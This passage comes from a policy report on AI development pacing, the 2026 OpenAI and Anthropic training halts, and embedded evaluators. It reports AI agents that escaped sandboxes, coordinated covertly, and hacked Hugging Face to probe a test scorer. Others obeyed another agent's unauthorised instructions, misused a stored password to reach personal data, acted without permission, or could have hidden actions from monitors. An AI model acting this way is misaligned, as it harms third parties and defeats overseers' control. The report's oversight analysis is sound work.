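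A wait also doesn't ensure that companies use the time well, since a company could spend all of it preparing capability experiments to run when the wait ends. Of the four rules, only the compute shares require a company to put resources into safety, and some safety research needs a lot of computing power. But the shares don't guarantee good research. The AI Futures Project's figures would give a company five times as much compute for safety as for capabilities, and the company might not have enough people with good ideas for using the safety compute.

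### Would progress jump when the wait ended?

Häggström's figure of 84 days is right only if nothing builds up during the waits. If researchers spent each wait collecting data and ideas that the new model could use on the fifteenth day, the company might recover much of the lost progress, so the true delay would be shorter. Researchers call such a build-up an overhang. The objection applies to any temporary limit, and the AI Futures Project accepts part of it, as its warning about stockpiled training data shows.

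The size of the jump depends on what accumulates, and little can accumulate during a 14-day wait. During a longer wait, a company could build up a queue of experiments, but its next model would soon face its own wait, so the restrictions would never all end on the same day. The nine-month rule carries more risk if a government repeals it suddenly, because the company will already have two or three generations of stronger models that it can put to work that day.

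Limits on the share of compute used for capability research could produce the largest jump when they end. Suppose a company uses 5% of its compute for this research for a year, during which its total compute doubles. If the limit then ends and the share rises to 50%, the company's research compute immediately grows tenfold, to twice what a 50% share would have provided at the start of the year. The AI Futures Project calls such unused potential "dry tinder". It worries about this more under an international agreement, which might last for years and leave much more hardware available when it collapsed, so its international plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The group considers such a mechanism less important for domestic rules, which it expects to last only about a year.

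Supporters reasonably reply that a tenfold increase in compute does not bring a tenfold increase in capability, and that a large training run still takes weeks or months. A government could also raise the capability share gradually, say from 5% to 10% and then 20%, and check the results at each stage. The wait may be valuable even if companies later catch up completely, as long as the safety work done in that time still applies to the stronger models. If that work doesn't apply, because the new models fail in ways that researchers could not have found in the old ones, a wait followed by a jump could be worse than steady progress, since people would have less time to adapt to each new level.

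### Can outsiders see whether a company keeps the rule?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps its 14-day promise. Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge where safety work ends and capability work begins, but Anthropic draws that line itself. The blog objects that the essay doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing the record. The blogger runs AI coding agents and has seen one ignore a written rule, so he trusts restrictions built into software more than instructions. He also notes that Amodei wrote that no one should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

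This criticism seems right about the trial as announced, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is breaking its promise or that nobody could check a similar one. Amodei answered in September that embedded evaluators would make pacing commitments verifiable. But thezvi observes that companies have so far given evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who couldn't see the research systems would have to take the company's word for which model did what.

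Compute shares should be easier to check, since the public can see the safety research and auditors can compare the rest of the compute use with records of work done for customers. For the more intrusive checks, the AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors could inspect confidential records and then have their memories wiped. It also suggests cryptographic proofs, which would let a company show it had followed a rule without revealing its secrets.

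As a simpler safeguard during a waiting period, the company could block its capability researchers' accounts from the new model and require other staff to state a purpose before using it. An evaluator could then test the block and read the usage log. Some people would still describe capability work as safety work, but they would have to do so in writing, and the evaluator could see from the log how much of the new model's time the company had classed as safety research.

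## What happened when developers paused and restarted in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training more than once in 2026, and each company made those decisions itself. These halts are the best practical evidence so far of how a developer stops and restarts work. OpenAI's first two halts followed a July attack by its own agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was running RL on several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked in sandboxes, mostly without internet access, and OpenAI intended most of them to work alone. But they could all reach an internal server that stored software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began leaving files on the server for one another and then found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both in late May,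 but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know how serious the activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warnings.

On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. The security team removed exposed passwords, closed one known hole and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, when OpenAI says the rebuild was complete, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

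This was arguably the first failed restart of the year. The security team had repaired a broken server without understanding what the agents had been using it for, so the repair was poor evidence that the tests could safely resume.

The main test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its products to see what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

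METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

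Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI staff discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. By then, agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought but had not been running them on these tests.

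OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced them. A rule that stopped training when such behaviour increased might therefore have prevented the attack. But OpenAI found the increase afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight.

### OpenAI's August halt

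OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI (2026) says it also deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

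On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued, and OpenAI stressed that it had not paused everything. The pause was therefore much narrower than the general pause that Amodei opposes.

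OpenAI set two kinds of conditions for restarting. Those for individual pieces of work were fairly concrete. Any work that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation, and RL training and tests that involved tools needed monitoring if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first. An outside inspector could check most of this.

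For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted "more evidence of alignment", partly from smaller runs. It set no threshold for that evidence, so an inspector could not have judged whether it was enough.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The post, dated 1 September, reported that Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's rejection of something it was trying to do in one test, and did not try to break into surrounding systems in a simulation based on the July incident.

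These results are better evidence for releasing Astra than for restarting the run, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra. The post gives no results from the smaller runs that were supposed to show whether the large one could go ahead. METR and Redwood had published their report two days before the restart, but it did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so it provides no evidence for them either.

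An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks", partly because everything was paused after the attack and partly because the company took longer over safety. OpenAI also described great cost and delays to its frontier research. The new monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI decided when to restart. In its account of the incident, it promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but did not name the people or teams who would have these powers.

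### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, much faster than in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents were back online. But the containment had failed again, less than a month after OpenAI judged it good enough for its largest run.

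OpenAI stopped more work this time, pausing RL training, evaluations and internal use of its frontier models. It used the time for safety and security work and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI based its decision to end the pause mainly on the results of an attack exercise and the repairs that followed. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI then patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that its stronger containment includes offline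 environments.

The exercise also helped other companies. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the danger, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

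OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This modest standard allows for routes that are hard to exploit, which a more capable model might manage, and for easy routes that the monitors would detect. Allowing the easy routes is reasonable only if the monitors are reliable and staff can stop a model quickly.

There was some reason to doubt the monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The Straits Times does not say whether OpenAI made the repairs before it resumed training.

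OpenAI published its explanation on 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. It had a good reason to keep the flaws secret until someone had fixed them, since a description would have helped attackers. But it could have announced in September, without describing the flaws, what result would allow training to resume. Outsiders could then have compared the actual result with that standard.

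OpenAI later pointed out that the pause also gave competitors an advantage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI paused.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month because the model had done badly in internal tests of honesty and asking permission. The decision applied only to the release, but the further RL that OpenAI hoped to do on the same base model would have had to wait until the wider pause ended on 1 October.

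The decision shows that a bad alignment result can lead OpenAI to give up a product, even if the model has caused no known harm outside the company. But it is not clear from the public reports how bad the result had to be, or what a later model, such as the GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI released in November, had to achieve.

### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic had similar problems over the summer. The company said in its share prospectus that four of its models reached real computer systems during safety tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A testing partner had left internet access on, despite instructions to turn it off. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model was stuck on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access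 to another organisation's system, and reached an individual's personal data.

As at OpenAI, the problem arose when models had both an impossible task and access to the internet. But Anthropic's models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because somebody had left the connection open. Better sandboxes would have helped only if someone had also checked that the testing partner was using them properly.

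Anthropic paused training in some of its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and tools that a model practises on. Training in other environments could continue. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave security work to pretraining researchers. Product teams stopped developing new features.

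Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". Such criteria are useful for a pacing regime because they set out in advance what a team must achieve and require someone to check whether it has. Axios does not report what the criteria were or who judged whether teams had met them, and Anthropic made the pauses public only around the end of the summer. Outsiders therefore could not tell at the time how demanding a standard the teams had met.

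### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic's other halt came before training began. In its share-sale prospectus of 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft of model weights, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. It warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

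On 30 November Amodei announced that the next pretraining run would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay the prospectus had already disclosed. That is probably right, since both accounts concern the next base model and the theft of weights, and six weeks is more than a month. If so, Amodei mainly added the dates, a second purpose (better alignment) and a promise about what would happen in January.

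He promised that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The published accounts give no measure of sufficient progress. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because "at least six weeks" is only a minimum and a run moved from November to January could slip by as much as 13 weeks.

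Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The delay is closer than the other halts to what supporters of pacing want, because the company raised its standard before it had a new model to worry about. It also had more time to prepare. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and was checking whether major new algorithms were safe and monitorable before using them in training.

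UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model for more testing. But it released Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

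These releases are consistent with the announcement, because a company can delay a future base model and still sell the models it already has. They also show that customers and investors would notice little of the harm to the company until models built on the delayed run reached the market. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could use up half of its lead.

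### The critics' charge and the companies' reply

The blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone sets the date and decides when its security and alignment work is ready. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run start. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk helps protect investors from being misled about the delay, but it doesn't show that the delay was long enough.

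The blogger also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic's warnings have tended to come close to product launches or fundraising, and the latest came 11 days after it listed its shares in a record offering that raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, and the blogger admits that he cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its prospectus, among the risks of buying its shares, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay for publicity.

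thezvi makes a different criticism in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest of pacing only if the whole industry did. The 14-day rule announced in November was a small step beyond that.

The companies can reply that they lost time and money by halting. OpenAI delayed a major release, stopped its frontier training for 11 days and gave up a model it had planned to sell. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In October he gave the example of Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months. Anthropic's income depends heavily on new models. Those less than six months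 old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

This is a good answer to the claim that the halts were only for show, but a weaker one to the objection that the developer chooses the date and the test, then judges the result. A company can make a sincere and expensive effort and still restart too early, as OpenAI's experience in September suggests. The costs also give a company a reason to restart sooner, which gets stronger with each week that its competitors keep training.

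The halts did try out measures that a regulator could require of developers: isolating and monitoring each piece of work before it resumes, having strong models attack the training environment, and pausing automatically when nobody can explain a serious alert. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can do the first two within weeks while keeping most of its business running. It also suggests that attack exercises should come before a restart, since the September exercise found ways out that OpenAI had not found before it restarted its largest run in August.

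But none of the halts tested what happens when a company wants to restart and someone else thinks the evidence is too weak. METR and Redwood could report what they found, but there is no sign that anyone outside the companies could have kept a run from starting. The critics are right about this, though the companies could partly answer them without a new law by publishing the standard for restarting at the start of a halt and letting an outside assessor confirm that they had met it before training resumed.

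In every case below, the company itself decided when to stop and whether to resume. A dash marks information missing from the published accounts.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Evidence published | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, disclosed 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra might be at the "Critical" level | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Description of the new controls; incident report on 26 August | Smaller-scale training, other research, products |
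| OpenAI's largest RL run, held until 28 August | The same | One planned run | New safety and security requirements; more evidence of alignment, with pass mark: — | Tests of Astra, published after the restart | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| OpenAI's wider pause, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | RL training, evaluations and internal use of frontier models | Repairs after AI agents attacked the environment; pass mark set in advance: — | Summary of flaws and repairs, 23 October | Safety and security work |
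| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Less honest than its predecessor; continued tasks without permission | Public release | — | — | Plans for more RL on the same base model |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Some higher-risk RL environments; new product features | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes; exit criteria for reassigned teams, with details: — | Description of the pauses and staff moves | Training in other environments |
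| Anthropic's pretraining run, November to January | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | Start of pretraining | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress; measure: — | Prospectus; essay describing the security work | Smaller-scale research; releases of existing models |

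## Who would check the evidence?

In each of these halts, the developer judged its own evidence. As a remedy, Amodei and other company leaders now propose embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for somebody else.

### How an embedded evaluation works

First, the developer chooses an evaluator. Some evaluators charge nothing. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 without pay before its September release, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold. Others are businesses. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced, belongs to the consultancy Accenture.

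The two sides then agree on access. To find out whether training taught a model to cheat, for example, the evaluator needs the training tasks, the model's scores, checkpoints from before and after training, and logs of what the model did. Questioning the finished model won't settle this. The evaluator also needs to talk to the researchers who designed the rewards, preferably without their managers present.

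Finally, the evaluator writes a report, the company asks for redactions, and the evaluator publishes what is left. An evaluator that discovers a breach can tell the company's managers and, if the terms allow, the board and the public, but it cannot stop a training run.

A company could weaken the process at any of these stages. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, a group of evaluation organisations set out what they consider the least that companies should accept. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

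- Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another or with the staff.
- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their evidence, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit.
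- Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues if they reach unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators can see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside the bank to notice dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

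The reason for placing supervisors inside banks also applies to AI companies. But a bank supervisor answers to the state, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss her. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures built up over decades. He thinks the six people Anthropic has admitted would spend most of their time just keeping up with its internal documents, but he would still rather have them there than not.

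Bank supervisors also differ from embedded evaluators in keeping most of what they learn confidential. They can do this because they have the power to make a bank change its behaviour. An embedded evaluator has no such power, so it puts pressure on a company mainly by publishing, which also puts the company's trade secrets at risk. Much of the argument over redactions follows from this. The public version of a report would matter less if a regulator could act on a confidential one.

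Amodei's proposed law would bring the two systems closer together. Evaluators could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, according to a summary by the conservative website Hot Air. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

The companies' early negotiating positions fell well short of their promises. Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over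 the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The new terms, which give Anthropic no veto, are a large improvement on those for METR's test of Opus 5.5 less than a month earlier. For that test, METR had ten business days of access through the programming interface, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final version.

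OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers will examine the models' internals during training runs. The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Apollo at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers |
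| Access | Office, company hardware, and internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Depends on what OpenAI and Apollo select for the assessment |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
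| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers with different terms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

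Anthropic says it needs the right to approve reports while new evaluators learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with the company. Some caution with newcomers is understandable, but a first-tier evaluator lacks the editorial control that the Forum treats as a minimum. A favourable first-tier report therefore deserves less weight than one from METR.

METR's access excludes model architecture, which is the clearest way it falls short of an employee's. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. When GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor, one suspected cause was recurrent depth, an architectural choice. An evaluator at Anthropic who noticed a similar decline in monitorability would need special permission to investigate that explanation.

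OpenAI's terms are further from the promise. thezvi welcomes the four assessors as credible but concludes the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord it signed in September and did not mention the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

Judging by the published terms, he is right. An employee can investigate something odd that nobody thought to include in the agreement. An assessor given selected checkpoints can answer the chosen question well but still miss a different problem. In July, for instance, the important evidence was on a server for software packages, where few people would have looked for an alignment failure.

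### What the Hugging Face inquiry could establish

METR and Redwood's inquiry into the July attack is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn after something has gone wrong. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not the reasoning behind it. Examining the damage would not have revealed the agents' aim, but their transcripts let the investigators count the participants and infer that the agents were mostly trying to find out how their test's scorer worked.

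The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reports. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An outsider who depends on the company for records can notice that a conversation breaks off in the middle, but will have more trouble noticing that a whole set of conversations is missing. Direct access to the logging system would reduce this problem, because the evaluator could run its own searches.

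OpenAI also redacted non-public information and commented on the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

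This admission is to their credit, and it shows how evaluators in a voluntary system can soften a report even when the company makes no threat. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If the law required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, much of the pressure would disappear, because the next developer could not refuse access over an earlier report.

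### Findings that outsiders cannot check

METR's study of the speed of progress at Anthropic had a different weakness, which was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses these redactions. METR itself had interviews with staff and results from unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal, Infobae reports.

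Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from the embedded scheme and had begun well before it.

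Anyone who favours pacing should take the second part of this argument seriously, since they would not want a company to publish a recipe for faster progress. But the same argument can justify withholding almost any evidence about how a company trains its models. Government bodies that work on evaluation have been asking for more openness. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes in its principles that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), makes maximum transparency the default.

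A second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it agreed with the first. This would give some of the benefit of replication without publishing the training recipe. But the companies' precautions against leaks make this harder. METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. In the October talks, the companies also discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such rules also make it harder for anyone to notice that one company's safeguards are much weaker than its rival's.

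Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own view. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but an AI evaluator often has to invent the test as well as judge the result. Other researchers cannot improve the test if they never see the evidence, so she thinks redactions also slow the development of the standards that auditors would need.

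### Government testing bodies

Government institutes don't depend on a developer's goodwill for funding, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. They can also find problems that a company's own tests missed, as the British institute did with GPT-6 Astra. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

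Their main weaknesses are political. The British institute has no authority over American companies, and for a time the US government blocked the transfer of American models to it. The Trump administration lifted the block in October, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. Oversight is unreliable if a government can cut off the examiner's access for its own reasons. The AI Futures Project notes that setting up a US agency with the power to compel audits might take an act of Congress.

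An institute that tests models only shortly before release will also learn little about what happened during training.

### Licensed auditors

Government-licensed private auditors would combine state authority with expertise from outside the civil service. The AI Futures Project compares them to the bodies that accredit colleges and the societies that certify ships. Shipowners pay the societies that inspect their vessels, so licensing doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it does let the government revoke the licence of an auditor who is too lenient.

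Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement for frontier developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. The requirement creates demand for audits that does not depend on a company's goodwill, so auditors should be less afraid that one critical report will end all such work. It helps less if the developer can replace its auditor with a more lenient one. A registry makes it easier to see who offers audits, but being listed is evidence of competence only if the state tests applicants and removes bad auditors. Neither measure can provide the settled methods that Cotra says are missing.

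### A panel of assessors

Under the AI Futures Project's monthly limit on risk, each assessor on the panel would have employee-level access to every frontier company. Each assessor's estimates would have the same weight in the average for every company, so a regulator could not favour one company by giving more weight to the assessor most lenient toward it.

Averaging helps most when the assessors make different mistakes. If each estimate has a typical error of σ, and any two assessors' errors have a correlation of ρ, a simple average of n estimates has a typical error of

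σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If five assessors' errors are unrelated, the error of their average estimate is about 0.45σ, where σ is the error of one assessor. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, it is about 0.82σ, and even 100 assessors would only reduce it to about 0.78σ. A high correlation is plausible when the assessors have read the same research, rely on the same company records and have worked for one another's organisations. The regulator would gain more by recruiting one competent assessor with a different background than by adding several similar ones.

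The regulator could also use the median, the middle estimate. In the earlier example of 0.3%, 0.6% and 3%, the average of 1.3% is over a 1% limit, but the median of 0.6% is under it. Using the median prevents one extreme assessor from deciding the result, but the regulator would also disregard an assessor who was the only one to spot a real danger.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the panel works only if competent assessors exist and the government gives their estimates significant weight. It also expects companies to press the assessors to find little risk. It recommends starting now to vet possible auditors, negotiate their access and work out how AI could assist them.

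### How independent are the evaluators?

Evaluators of frontier AI often come from the same organisations and rely on the same donors as its developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and finds that many have funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are two of OpenAI's four assessors, so agreement between them would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between assessors without such ties.

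Developers have helped METR too. The earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and compute credits. To keep people from assuming that somebody was already checking, it also explains that METR had no formal oversight role.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard is meant to secure independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, deals weakly with ties to family and friends, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of their father, who is also an investor in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times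 his salary. The case is exaggerated, but a job offer during an evaluation is easy to imagine in a field this small.

Hot Air goes further, claiming that the outside auditors are only legally separate from Anthropic and that Amodei's law would put his associates in charge of his competitors. It supports this partly with gossip about people's private lives, which doesn't show how anyone reached a finding. The worry about competitors is more reasonable, because shared beliefs could make evaluators too alarmed as well as too lenient, and a rival that expected a hostile evaluator would have grounds to object.

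METR's published record counts against the charge that it simply approves what Anthropic does. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Still, neither review obliged Anthropic to change its plans.

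Some remedies are fairly simple. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose the limits on their access. Barring evaluators from taking a job with a developer for a year or two after evaluating it would deal with the pending offer in Bak-Coleman's example. A levy on frontier developers could provide what the Forum calls for, funding that continues after an unwelcome report, with a public body choosing who evaluates whom.

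Stricter rules would also shrink the already small group of qualified evaluators. Hot Air says that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has the necessary expertise, and many of those who do acquired it by working at one. A regulator that excluded everyone who had worked in the industry, received its grants or had a close friend there might be left with independent evaluators who could not tell when a company's explanation was wrong. Mixed teams seem a better answer for the next few years, with former insiders to interpret the records and people from fields such as aviation safety or financial audit to question them. The former insiders would have to disclose their ties and could not evaluate their old employers.

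## Who could permit or forbid a training run?

In the United States, developers' own executives hold almost all the authority to act on an evaluator's findings. States make companies publish safety plans, and the federal government has held back a release, but no American law yet clearly lets a public body stop a frontier training run because it is unsafe.

### Who decides inside the companies

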